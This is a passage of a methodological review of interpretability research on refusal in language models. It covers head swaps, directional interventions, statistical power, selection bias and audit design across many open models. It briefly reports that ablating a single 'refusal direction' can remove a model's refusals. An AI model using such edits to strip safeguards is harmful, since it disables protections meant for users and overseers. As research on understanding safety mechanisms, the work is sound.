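The evidence comes from 12 models made by six companies. For each model, Frank used 120 pairs of prompts and picked two heads. The first has the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency among the heads he swapped. The second is the head whose directional intervention most reduced the loss on the control answer. Layer and head numbers start from zero.

| Model | Head chosen by swaps | Necessity (% of gap) | Head chosen by directional intervention | Effect (nats per token) |
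|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.4 | L13.H2 | 1.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 3.0 | L23.H15 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | L13.H7 | 3.4 | L13.H7 | 1.422 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 2.4 | L18.H15 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 1.0 | L31.H25 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.1 | L22.H7 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 1.9 | L24.H7 | 0.129 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 4.7 | L19.H23 | 0.110 |
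| Phi-4 (14B) | L38.H25 | 2.6 | L24.H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 3.2 | L56.H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 2.0 | L23.H48 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 1.3 | L77.H5 | 0.016 |

To examine the effect of size, Frank compares a smaller and a larger model from the same generation in four families.

| Pair | Directional effect | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 (8 times weaker) | 8.4% to 1.9% |
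| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 (1.3 times weaker) | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 to 0.083 (17 times weaker) | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 (58 times weaker) | 2.4% to 1.3% |

The headline figure is therefore the most extreme of four, and the other three range from 1.3 to 17. By the geometric mean of the four pairs, the directional effect is about ten times weaker in the larger model, while necessity is only about 1.4 times weaker. This contrast is the main evidence that swaps lose less of their effect in the larger model.

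### How the claim changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Frank had results for nine models and called swaps "more reliable" than ablation. By the fourth version, he had results for twelve models and had changed "more reliable" to "only reliable". He kept that wording in the ICML abstract and added that swaps detect the same arrangement of gate and amplifiers in all twelve models.

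In the sixth version, Frank still reports the four ratios but claims only that, among the methods tested, swaps remain "informative" as the directional effects weaken. He now describes the results for the nine models outside his main analysis as screens for candidate heads. He says these results do not show that the models share a mechanism or that the heads selected in different models correspond to one another.

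He also changed his account of what he had measured. In the sixth version, he describes the procedure that earlier versions call ablation as the directional intervention with a strength of 5. The swap now covers every shared prompt position instead of only the last one, and he scores it by the loss instead of direct logit attribution.

The numbers barely changed, although procedures this different should give different numbers. For the eight models in the size pairs, the sixth version reports the same directional effects as an earlier version, and the same necessity figures for all but Phi-4. For Phi-4, the earlier version gives a range of 1.3% to 2.6% across a band of layers, and the sixth gives only 2.6%. As with the three main models, it seems likely that Frank corrected the description and kept the results.

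This matters for the 58-fold claim because most readers of the ICML abstract would take "per-head ablation" to mean removing a head's contribution. The panel contains no results for zero, mean or resample ablation, so it cannot show that any of these methods weakens in larger models.

### Different units and different heads

The panel has a basic problem even as a comparison between swaps and the directional intervention, because necessity is a percentage of the gap in loss between the two prompts, while the directional effect is in nats per token. Suppose the gap is 4 nats in a small model and 0.4 in a large one, and a head closes 2% of it in both. In nats, the head's effect would be ten times smaller in the large model (0.008 rather than 0.08), although its share of the gap is the same.

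Frank gives enough detail to estimate one of the gaps, which the panel does not list. For the gate in Qwen3-8B, the product of average necessity and average sufficiency is 0.000918 in raw units. These averages are 1.127% and 0.336% of the gap, respectively, so the gap must be about 4.9 nats per token. The directional effect of L22.H7 is then about 2.8% of the gap, compared with 1.1% for the gate's necessity. The same conversion for the two Qwen2.5 models would show how much of the 58-fold drop remains once the units match.

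The two columns also describe different heads in eight of the 12 models. The methods choose the same head only in Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini, GLM-Z1-9B and Qwen3-32B. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the directional figures are for L18.H15 and L77.H5, while the necessity figures are for L25.H1 and L79.H11. To show that one method misses a head that the other still detects, a researcher would have to apply both to that head. Among the large models, Qwen3-32B comes closest to this test, because both methods rank L56.H3 first.

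### How much of the drop is due to size

The panel as a whole gives little sign that model size determines the directional effect. Mistral-7B has the smallest effect, at 0.015, slightly below Qwen2.5-72B at 0.016. Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size as Mistral-7B, but its effect is 60 times as large, so two models of similar size can differ by as much as the two models behind the 58-fold claim.

In the Llama models, the effect instead grows about tenfold with size, from 0.039 at 3 billion parameters to 0.382 at 70 billion. These models come from different releases, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, which may be why Frank did not treat them as a size pair. Including them would have given four pairs in which the effect falls with size and one in which it rises sharply.

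Across all 12 models, size has a rank correlation of −0.35 with the directional effect and −0.34 with necessity. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The results are weak evidence that both effects decline with size, and they show no sign that one follows size more closely than the other.

Qwen2.5-7B is also an odd baseline for a claim about refusal, because it refused only 4% (about one) of the 24 political prompts in a small screen, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B. (An earlier version described refusals as falling from 33% to 0% over three generations, starting with Qwen2.5-7B.) If Frank used political prompts for the Qwen2.5 pair, as he did for Qwen3-8B, the 7B model's directional effect of 0.906 mostly reflects how answers to sensitive questions differ from answers to controls. A drop from that level would then be weak evidence about how well ablation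 finds refusal heads.

### Whether the directional screen missed any gates

The second part of the claim, that ablation misses gates, requires other evidence that a gate exists. Frank's knockouts provide it in his three main models. In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the directional intervention ranked the gate first.

In Qwen3-8B, ablation ranked the gate sixth, which may be what the abstract means by a miss. But that rank put the gate among the ten heads that Frank swapped. Direct logit attribution was the method that missed the gate.

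Frank reports no knockouts for the other nine models. So when the two methods select different heads in one of these models, either method could be wrong, or both heads could matter in different ways. His selection rule adds to the uncertainty because the head it selected in Llama-3.3-70B has no positive sufficiency.

In three of the nine models, the head chosen by swaps is in the last layer (L27 in Llama-3.2-3B, L31 in Mistral-7B and L79 in Qwen2.5-72B). No attention head comes after it, so it cannot trigger later amplifier heads. Only that layer's MLP block can still respond to its output. These heads may well push directly towards or away from the control answer, but they cannot be the kind of gate that Frank describes in his three main models. The 58-fold figure comes from Qwen2.5-72B, so the swaps also did not identify a gate at the size where ablation is supposed to miss it.

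The same problem may affect how Frank interpreted the position of the selected heads. In all four size pairs, the head chosen by swaps sits deeper in the larger model. In Gemma-2, for example, it moves from 50% to 90% of the way through the network, and in Qwen3 from 47% to 88%. In an earlier version, Frank suggested that larger models need more layers to detect sensitive content before they can act on it. He drops this explanation in the sixth version and only describes the change in depth. The change could also occur because the procedure selects gates in some small models and output heads in large ones.

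### The case for the claim

The original claim still has some support. The directional effect is smaller in the larger model in all four pairs, and in three of them the drop is far bigger than any drop in necessity. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four would fall one time in 16, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong. Selecting the top head in each model also makes the figures less certain than they look.

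More backup heads could plausibly explain the decline. Larger models may also divide the same work among more heads, which would fit the ICML abstract's description of gates and amplifiers as single heads in small models and bands of heads in larger ones.

But redundancy should weaken necessity too, because a necessity test misses backups just as ablation does. Redundancy could explain why both measures decline in three of the four pairs, but not why one declines so much faster than the other.

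Larger models may spread the relevant signal over several directions within each head, which could explain why the directional intervention weakens as models grow. It changes only one direction, whereas a swap would transfer them all. Swaps would then have an advantage, but only over methods that target a single direction, because zeroing the head would also remove every direction.

A fair test would apply the swap, the directional intervention and at least one form of whole-head ablation to the same heads at the same positions, and report every effect as a share of the gap. In the larger models, it would also need knockouts to establish which heads are gates. Frank has published his code and data, and all 12 models have public weights, so the main obstacle is the compute needed to run the largest ones.

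### Attention design and size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), also in ICML's 2026 listing, reaches a very different conclusion about size. It argues that the design of a model's attention layers predicts the concentration of its circuits better than its number of parameters does.

The argument rests on comparing two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model generates text. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

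Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, in order of their effect, and counted how many ablations it took to do 80% damage to a task. The three tasks were choosing the right name in sentences like those about Mary and John, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The recall task used one set of facts that the individual model could recall and a shared set of only those that every model in the family could recall.

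| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts (own set) | Facts (shared set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-sequence task, so its figure for that task means little. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports eight ablations in one passage but one in the results table.

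Within each family, larger models do not consistently need more ablations. On its own set of facts, Pythia-6.9B needs far fewer than Pythia-160M, while on repeated sequences it needs slightly more than Pythia-1.4B. The choice of prompts can affect the number of ablations needed more than either of these differences in model size. For Pythia-6.9B, switching from its own facts to the shared ones raises the number from 4 to 93.

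The gap between the families is larger, but part of it probably comes from how Venkatesh counts ablations. In the Qwen2.5 models, one ablation removes a set of values shared by several query heads, which disables six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. If the six ablations for repeated sequences in Qwen2.5-7B each removed a different set, they disabled 42 query heads, more than the 28 that had to be disabled in Pythia-6.9B. An auditor who changes one query head's *z*, as Frank does, should not expect effects this large.

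Some of the damage may also be general. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same group of heads in the first layer ranked highest for both names and facts, and disabling it reduced accuracy on facts to 1.7%. A component that early could easily do something that almost every task requires. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm, but this doesn't show what ablating an arbitrary group in the first layer would do. Huang's check, measuring the effect of the same ablation on an unrelated task, would be more informative.

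The two families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would require models alike in everything else. So the paper is stronger evidence that a circuit's concentration doesn't depend on model size alone than that it depends on grouped-query attention.

Grouped-query attention cannot explain the differences within Frank's panel, since all 12 of his models share keys and values among heads in some form. Qwen2.5-7B offers a more relevant comparison because it appears in both papers. In its family, the directional effect drops 58-fold between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but Venkatesh found no loss of concentration on names or facts between 0.5 and 7 billion. These results do not conflict, because the size ranges meet only at 7 billion and the interventions and tasks differ. Venkatesh did not test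 refusal or any other safety behaviour, and lists this as an open question.

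## How many prompts and models an audit needs

Swapping one head between two given prompts gives the same result every time, but an auditor needs statistics to draw conclusions about prompts and models she has not tested. Her audit has three separate sample sizes: the numbers of prompt pairs, heads and models. The number of prompt pairs limits what she can say about other prompts of the same kind. The more heads she searches, the more likely she is to find a large effect by chance. The number of models limits what she can say about language models in general, and adding prompt pairs does not make up for testing few models.

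Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting this preference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance.

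Card and colleagues found that many language benchmarks were too small for the comparisons researchers made with them. Claimed improvements on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, averaged 0.63 percentage points, but its 1,725 examples were only enough to reliably detect improvements of about 1.62 points or more.

### Counting prompt pairs

Let *d* be a head's average effect divided by the standard deviation of that effect across prompt pairs. If swapping a head lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then d = 0.25. The average over *n* pairs has a standard error of 0.2/√n, so the average divided by its standard error is about d√n. The result is significant if this ratio exceeds a threshold, z_alpha. It will do so with the desired probability if d√n = z_alpha + z_power, which gives:

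n = ((z_alpha + z_power) / d)²

For one head tested at a two-sided 5% significance level with 80% power, z_alpha is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84. With d = 0.25, the ratio in brackets is 2.80/0.25 = 11.2. Its square is 125.4, so the auditor needs 126 pairs.

An auditor who tests ten heads at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive for each head that has no effect. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of heads, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

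| Heads tested | Level per head | z_alpha | Pairs needed for d = 0.25 | Power with 120 pairs | Smallest d for 80% power with 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 126 | 78% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.81 | 213 | 47% | 0.33 |
| 1,152 | 0.00004 | 4.09 | 389 | 9% | 0.45 |

Searching every head in Qwen3-8B instead of ten therefore requires less than twice as many pairs, but the simple procedure would need about 1.8 million forward passes instead of 8,520. Computation is the main obstacle to an exhaustive search, since writing a few hundred more prompts would be comparatively easy.

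Using too few pairs also exaggerates results. With Frank's 24 discovery pairs, a single head's effect would be significant only if the observed *d* exceeded 0.40. If the true *d* were 0.25, every significant positive result would overstate it by at least 60%.

The formula assumes that averages over pairs are roughly normal and that the pairs are independent. The second assumption is doubtful for Frank's political prompts, which consist of eight pairs on each of 15 subjects. A head that responds strongly to one Tiananmen question will probably respond to the others. If effects within a subject have a correlation *r*, and each subject has *m* pairs, the effective number of pairs is:

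effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The 120 pairs provide as much information as 71 independent pairs if r = 0.1, and as much as 39 if r = 0.3.

The number of relevant pairs may be smaller still. Qwen3-8B refused between nine and 44 of the 120 political prompts, depending on who labelled the answers. If an analysis used only the refused pairs, the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power would be a *d* of 0.93 with nine pairs and 0.42 with 44. An auditor studying refusal should therefore count the prompts the model refuses before deciding whether she has enough.

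### When a few pairs are enough

Halving *d* quadruples *n*, the number of pairs needed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, which corresponds to *d* = 2. The formula then gives two pairs, though using so few would be unwise. When they estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which puts *d* below 1.

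Larger interventions can also give stable results with few pairs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares swaps on 50 pairs with swaps on 100. The largest effect changed by a median of 0.010, measured as a difference in probability. Five of 119 comparisons differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. These swaps targeted tokens, objects and strips of an image, so their effects were probably much larger than the effect of swapping one attention head.

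The number of prompts also depends on how precise the claim is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), restoring a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovered most of the original behaviour on the task with Mary and John. It took 102 prompts to show that recovery was at least 90%, and 357 to show that it was at least 95%. Both figures come from a method that lets researchers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. An older bound, which takes less advantage of the low variance in the results, needed 1,875 prompts for the 90% claim.

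Card and colleagues advise simulating a planned experiment under a range of plausible effect sizes. For a refusal audit, the auditor can take the standard deviation from a small pilot, generate many artificial datasets and count how often her test detects the effect. They advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, because an effect overestimated by chance would make the experiment look better powered than it was.

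### The sign-flip test

Frank used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the score of the gate in Qwen3-8B. If a head had no systematic effect, its necessity on any pair would be as likely to be positive as negative, and so would its sufficiency. Randomly reversing the signs of these results should then produce scores similar to the real one.

A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a head has these results on three pairs:

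| Pair | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The product of the averages is 0.0015. Reversing both signs for pair 3 changes the averages to 0.057 and 0.01 and lowers their product to about 0.0006. Three pairs allow eight combinations of signs, and only the original one gives a product as large as 0.0015, so p = 1/8. With three pairs, p cannot be lower than this, even if the effect is perfectly consistent.

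120 pairs allow far too many combinations of reversals to list, so Frank drew 10,000 at random. He reversed necessity and sufficiency together for each pair and applied the same reversals to all ten heads, which preserves any correlation between the two measures or between heads. As in the original score, he counted negative averages as zero.

He then compared the gate's real product with the largest product among the ten heads in each random draw. This corrects for having picked the best of the ten. The gate's product was 0.000918, while the largest random product averaged 0.000022. None of the 10,000 draws matched the gate, which gives p = (0 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.0001, the lowest value the test can produce with 10,000 draws.

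If the pairs are independent, the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The observed product is about 70 times the gate's own average under random reversals. If the reversed averages are roughly normal and not negatively correlated, this ratio implies that the geometric mean of *d* over necessity and sufficiency is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. By the table above, 120 pairs are about right for testing ten heads with effects of that size.

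But a low p-value for the product does not show that both effects are real. Suppose a head's necessity is ten standard errors above zero and its sufficiency is half a standard error above zero, which could easily be due to chance. If the two measures were uncorrelated, the product would still be larger than in over 99% of random draws. Testing each measure separately would be more convincing, since Frank's distinction between triggers and amplifiers depends on sufficiency. If *d* is 0.25 for both and the tests are independent, an auditor needs about 165 pairs for an 80% chance that both are significant.

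A second change would account for the grouping of prompts by subject. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, uses 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions each. Questions about the same personas are not independent, so its test flips the signs of all 20 results for a pair together. Frank could do the same for his 15 subjects, which would allow 32,768 sign combinations, enough for a consistent effect to reach a very low p-value.

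### How stable the rankings are

The sign-flip test checks whether a head has any effect. To check whether the same heads would rank highest with other prompts, Frank used bootstrap resampling. He drew 24 pairs at random with replacement from his 24 discovery pairs, so an average draw contained about 15 different pairs. He then ranked the heads again and compared the new top ten with the original, repeating the whole procedure 2,000 times.

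He measured the agreement with the Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Two top tens that share eight heads have an index of 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share nine have an index of 9/11, or 0.82. The average was 0.66 for direct logit attribution, so about two of the ten heads typically changed. It was 0.92 for the directional intervention, so usually at most one head changed.

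The comparison somewhat favours the directional intervention, because Frank applied it only to candidate heads, while attribution ranked all 1,152. With fewer heads in the ranking, fewer can displace those in the top ten. An earlier version of the paper also reports a perfect index of 1.0 for the top ten heads in the swap test, but he swapped only ten heads, so the same ten had to make up the top ten in every draw. How often the gate ranked first would be more informative.

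Ranking heads can take many more pairs than detecting them, especially when their effects are as close as those of the gate and L22.H7. If the difference between two heads has a *d* of 0.1, detecting it with 80% power takes about 785 pairs.

With 16 pairs, Frank's leading candidate in Llama-3.2-3B was L13.H18, in the middle of the network, but with 120 pairs it was L27.H1, in the last layer. Even for a single head, 16 pairs are enough to detect only effects with a *d* of about 0.7 or more, so chance could easily have produced the first result. The larger set may also have contained different kinds of prompts. Frank cites this case as a reason for using at least 120 pairs, but the ranking could still change with more.

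Circuits made of connections seem less stable than Frank's lists of heads. Méloux and colleagues studied three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and searched for a circuit in each one. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, and the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2. They tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if the index reaches 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

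More prompts of the same form may not help if the circuit depends on the form. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The sentences were written from several templates. These templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over all the sentences would have produced a circuit that described neither group well.

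Méloux and colleagues got a milder result, an average index of 0.799, when they paraphrased whole datasets. They compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Both results are a reason to vary the wording as well as the subject of the prompts in a refusal audit. An auditor with 120 questions of the form "What happened at...?" would have 120 pairs but only one template.

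### Selection bias

Selection bias, or the winner's curse, arises when a researcher picks the largest of several estimates and reports it as if she had chosen it in advance. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare many treatments, explains that an estimate is more likely to be the largest if random error has pushed it up.

Suppose an auditor swaps ten heads that have no effect and measures each head's necessity with a standard error of one percentage point. Her estimates will scatter around zero, and the largest will average about 1.5 points. With 1,152 such heads, the largest would average about 3.3 points.

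In Frank's 12-model panel, every listed necessity except Gemma-2-2B's is between 1.0% and 4.7%. The panel has no error bars, so readers cannot tell how much of a figure such as Mistral-7B's 1.0% comes from selection. The bias may be smaller than in the example because Frank selected heads by the sum of necessity and sufficiency. If the two measures had independent errors of equal size, the expected bias in necessity would be about 1.1 standard errors.

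The standard error of one point is only an illustration, and the actual standard error for Qwen3-8B must be much lower. In the sign-flip test, the best product among ten heads averaged only 2% of the gate's product, so selecting from those ten heads cannot explain the gate's score. The other models need the same check.

The most direct remedy is to choose the head on one set of pairs and measure it on another. If the sets are independent, errors that raised the head's score in the first will not recur in the second. *Readable, Faithful, Used* does this for 1,089 candidate locations. It selects the best location on three prompt templates and scores it on a fourth. Separately, it selects on half the data and scores on the other half, over 200 random splits. Its headline figures come from data not used for selection.

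A researcher without fresh prompts can instead shrink the largest estimates towards the average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several of these corrections and finds that the best choice depends on the size of the true effects and on whether the researcher wants an unbiased estimate, a reliable interval or a good decision. Prompts are easy enough to write that most auditors should not need these corrections.

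### Detecting a change in written answers

Yes-or-no outcomes usually require larger samples because each response provides little information. In Frank's human-labelled test of Phi-4-mini, each condition had 33 responses, and all 33 responses without an intervention were refusals. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, would find a significant change only if at least six responses under the intervention were non-refusals (p = 0.024), since five would give p = 0.053.

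Six non-refusals are 18% of 33, but an intervention that truly lowered refusals by 18 points would produce fewer than six almost half the time. The true drop must be about 23 points for an 80% chance of seeing six or more. A Bonferroni correction for all five comparisons with the baseline would raise the minimum from six non-refusals to eight and the detectable drop to about 30 points.

The test could therefore easily detect the effect of the ten-head group but had little chance of detecting a modest effect of the gate alone. If human raters had labelled all 120 responses in each condition and found 120 refusals at baseline, six non-refusals (5%) would again have been enough, and the detectable drop would have been about 7 points.

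### Why twelve out of twelve is weak evidence

Every model has a head that scores higher than the others, so finding a top head in all 12 models is no evidence of a common mechanism. A positive score for the top head isn't much evidence either. If a model has ten heads with no effect and independent errors, the chance that the largest estimate is positive is 1,023 in 1,024. The chance that all 12 such models have a positive top score is about 99%.

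A count of successes is informative only if a model can fail the test. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports such a test, a screen for heads involved in specific computations. The screen found a selective group of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. In two others, disabling the heads also damaged unrelated abilities, and the remaining three did not meet the standard for selectivity. This result is stronger evidence than 12 successes out of 12 from a procedure that always names a head.

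A separate significance test for each model would make the panel more informative. If none of the 12 models had a real effect, an average of 0.6 would pass a 5% test by chance, and the probability of three or more passing would be only about 2%.

That calculation wrongly treats the 12 models as independent. Four are Qwen models, and Gemma, Llama and Phi have two each. Models from one developer often share data, design and training methods. If results for models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the panel's average would be about as precise as an average over seven independent models. The comparison between small and large models has only four pairs. With fewer than six pairs, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the 5% level, even if every pair differs in the same direction.

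Correcting for many tests does not make up for having few model families. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of flattery and lying, applies three interventions to six models. Of the 18 results, 14 remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. This supports the findings for those six models, three of which are Gemma-2 models and two of which are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The correction does not estimate how likely the same result is in a model from another developer.

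### A design for a larger audit

An auditor could divide her prompts into a discovery set and a held-out set, with different subjects and templates in each. On the discovery set, she can screen heads by any method, swap the most promising ones and choose a single candidate. She then tests only that candidate on the held-out set, so she doesn't need to correct for the ten heads she compared earlier.

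To test necessity and sufficiency separately at an effect size of d = 0.25, an auditor needs about 165 independent held-out pairs. If she writes eight pairs per subject and pairs on the same subject have a correlation of 0.1, she needs about 281. With two pairs per subject she needs only about 182, so it is better to spread the pairs over many subjects.

The auditor should swap a set of random heads on the same held-out pairs. Huang's matched control heads required no extra model runs because they came from a ranking that already covered every head in GPT-2 small. In Qwen3-8B, she could use the 31 other heads in the gate's layer. If the gate scored higher than all of them, p would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Swapping all 32 heads on 182 pairs would take about 12,000 forward passes if she stored each pair's unmodified runs.

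Each model also needs its own null result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to a network of the same design with random weights, and calls this a low bar. The bar would be very low for refusal, because a random network would barely distinguish a sensitive prompt from its control. A stricter test would repeat the whole search, including the choice of the top head, on pairs of harmless prompts about different subjects. If the top head scored just as well there, the score on the sensitive pairs would probably reflect the change of subject.

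A failed test is informative only if the procedure could have succeeded. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes such a check on Pythia models. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the other prompt's answer, while swaps at the best layer transferred it in 92% to 98% of cases for models of at least 160 million parameters. A refusal audit could run a similar check by swapping the whole residual stream at a late layer, which should have a large effect if the code works.

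To combine the models, the auditor can use a hierarchical analysis, which estimates the variation at each level separately:

effect on a pair = overall average + family difference + model difference + subject difference + remaining variation

She would apply it to the held-out effects of the heads that the same procedure chose in each model. The analysis pulls imprecise results towards the average, so a model with noisy data is less likely to appear exceptional. It also estimates how much the effect varies between models, which determines what effect she can expect in a new model. With only six developers, her estimate of the variation between families would be rough.

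The same analysis shows that adding models reduces the error of the average more than adding pairs does. The necessities in Frank's panel have a standard deviation of about two points between models. Suppose each model's necessity has a standard error of 0.5 points with 120 pairs. If the 12 models are independent, the standard error of their average is √((2² + 0.5²)/12), or about 0.60 points. Doubling the pairs to 240 per model lowers it only to 0.59, while doubling the models to 24 lowers it to 0.42.

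## What other studies find inside refusal

In Frank's account, one upstream head helps start a push towards refusal, and later heads strengthen it. Other researchers, using different models and measurements, have also found early heads that respond to harmful content and influence later ones, but they found them in groups. None of the studies discussed here traces refusal to a single head.

### From six heads to one direction

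Some early activation swaps in studies of refusal used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from Meta with 1,024 attention heads. Every prompt had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 ending in a harmful object such as a bomb and 16 in a harmless one such as a pie. The experimenters inserted activations from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a harmless one, and measured how much more likely "Sorry" was than "Sure" as the first word of the reply.

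Six heads in layers 5 to 10 stood out, all acting at a formatting token after the instruction. Swapping all six together made the model reluctant to help with harmless requests, and doubling their contribution produced explicit refusals. The model would refuse to explain how to make a pie while still talking about pies, so the heads seem to have carried information that a request was harmful, rather than the name of the harmful object. When the experimenters suppressed the heads on harmful prompts, the model still refused. The six heads were enough to cause refusal, but other routes could too, as in the maximum circuit described earlier.

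Later work focused more on directions in the residual stream. As Reblitz-Richardson recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal, and that a small edit can remove it. Other researchers continued to study attention heads. *From Detection to Refusal* credits Zhou and colleagues (2025), among others, with showing that editing a small set of heads can strengthen refusal.

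Newer results complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero. In a separate test, removing the direction from the residual stream at only one layer raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests that it had answered before and answered 17 that it had refused. Removing random directions at the same layer changed none of its decisions. The direction matters to refusal, but the effect of removing it depends on the method.

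Since the Llama-2 experiments, researchers have also begun to ask which components write the refusal signal, what they read, and whether one group of components depends on another.

### Swapping a whole group of heads

*From Detection to Refusal* provides the closest comparison with Frank's gates. It used 51 pairs of harmful and neutral prompts that differ by as little as one word, such as "bomb" and "model" in a request for instructions. The two prompts in each pair have the same length, which avoids the misaligned positions that affect some of Frank's pairs.

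The researchers scored every head by its attention from the last token of the prompt to the changed word:

detection score = attention on the harmful prompt − attention on the neutral prompt

They called the highest-scoring heads detection heads. To find refusal heads, they had the model answer both prompts, averaged the residual stream over each answer, and took the difference between the averages as a refusal direction. Refusal heads are those that write most strongly along this direction while the model answers harmful prompts.

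They then swapped the output of the detection heads, as a group, between the two prompts in each pair. The outcome was the share of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution that the swap closed:

| Model | Neutral output in harmful run | Harmful output in neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
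| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads have a substantial effect in both directions. Everything upstream of them stays the same, so the change in the refusal heads must come from the swap. This means the two groups don't merely respond to the same earlier component.

A group swap can have a much larger effect than a single-head swap simply because the effects add up. In another experiment, the researchers selected the top 3% of heads, which would be about 31 heads in Llama-2-7B. If swapping each head closed 1% of the gap and the effects were additive, swapping all 31 would close 31%.

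Swapping a group of heads also reveals effects that depend on several heads at once. In the maximum circuit, the push towards refusal disappears only if both heads are given their neutral outputs. In the minimum circuit, the push appears in the neutral run only if both heads are given their harmful outputs.

The total effect of a group swap doesn't show how much each head contributes. One important head and 30 with no effect could produce the same result as 31 heads with small effects. A researcher could distinguish these cases by repeating the swap, leaving out a different head each time. If a single head is the trigger, leaving it out should remove most of the effect.

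In all six models, inserting the harmful output into the neutral run had a larger effect than the reverse. The two effects would be equal if the contributions were purely additive, so the heads must interact with something else. Redundancy is a plausible explanation. On a harmful prompt, other components may keep the refusal heads active when the detection heads change, whereas on a neutral prompt the detection heads' signal may be enough to activate the refusal heads.

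The swaps don't establish that these heads detect harm, because the heads might only carry the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, where later components classify it as harmful. The Llama-2 experiments offer some evidence against this, since the model's output was still about pies, but they involved different heads. The researchers compared ablating the detection heads with ablating random heads, and the random ablations barely changed the refusal heads' contribution. Swapping random groups of the same size would provide a similar check on the percentages in the table.

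### The exception in Llama-3

Llama-3-8B behaved differently: giving the detection heads their neutral output closed less than 1% of the gap, and the reverse swap closed 18.2%. The gap was also much smaller than in the other models. The researchers suggest that the route from detection to refusal is more diffuse in Llama-3, or that refusal partly bypasses these heads.

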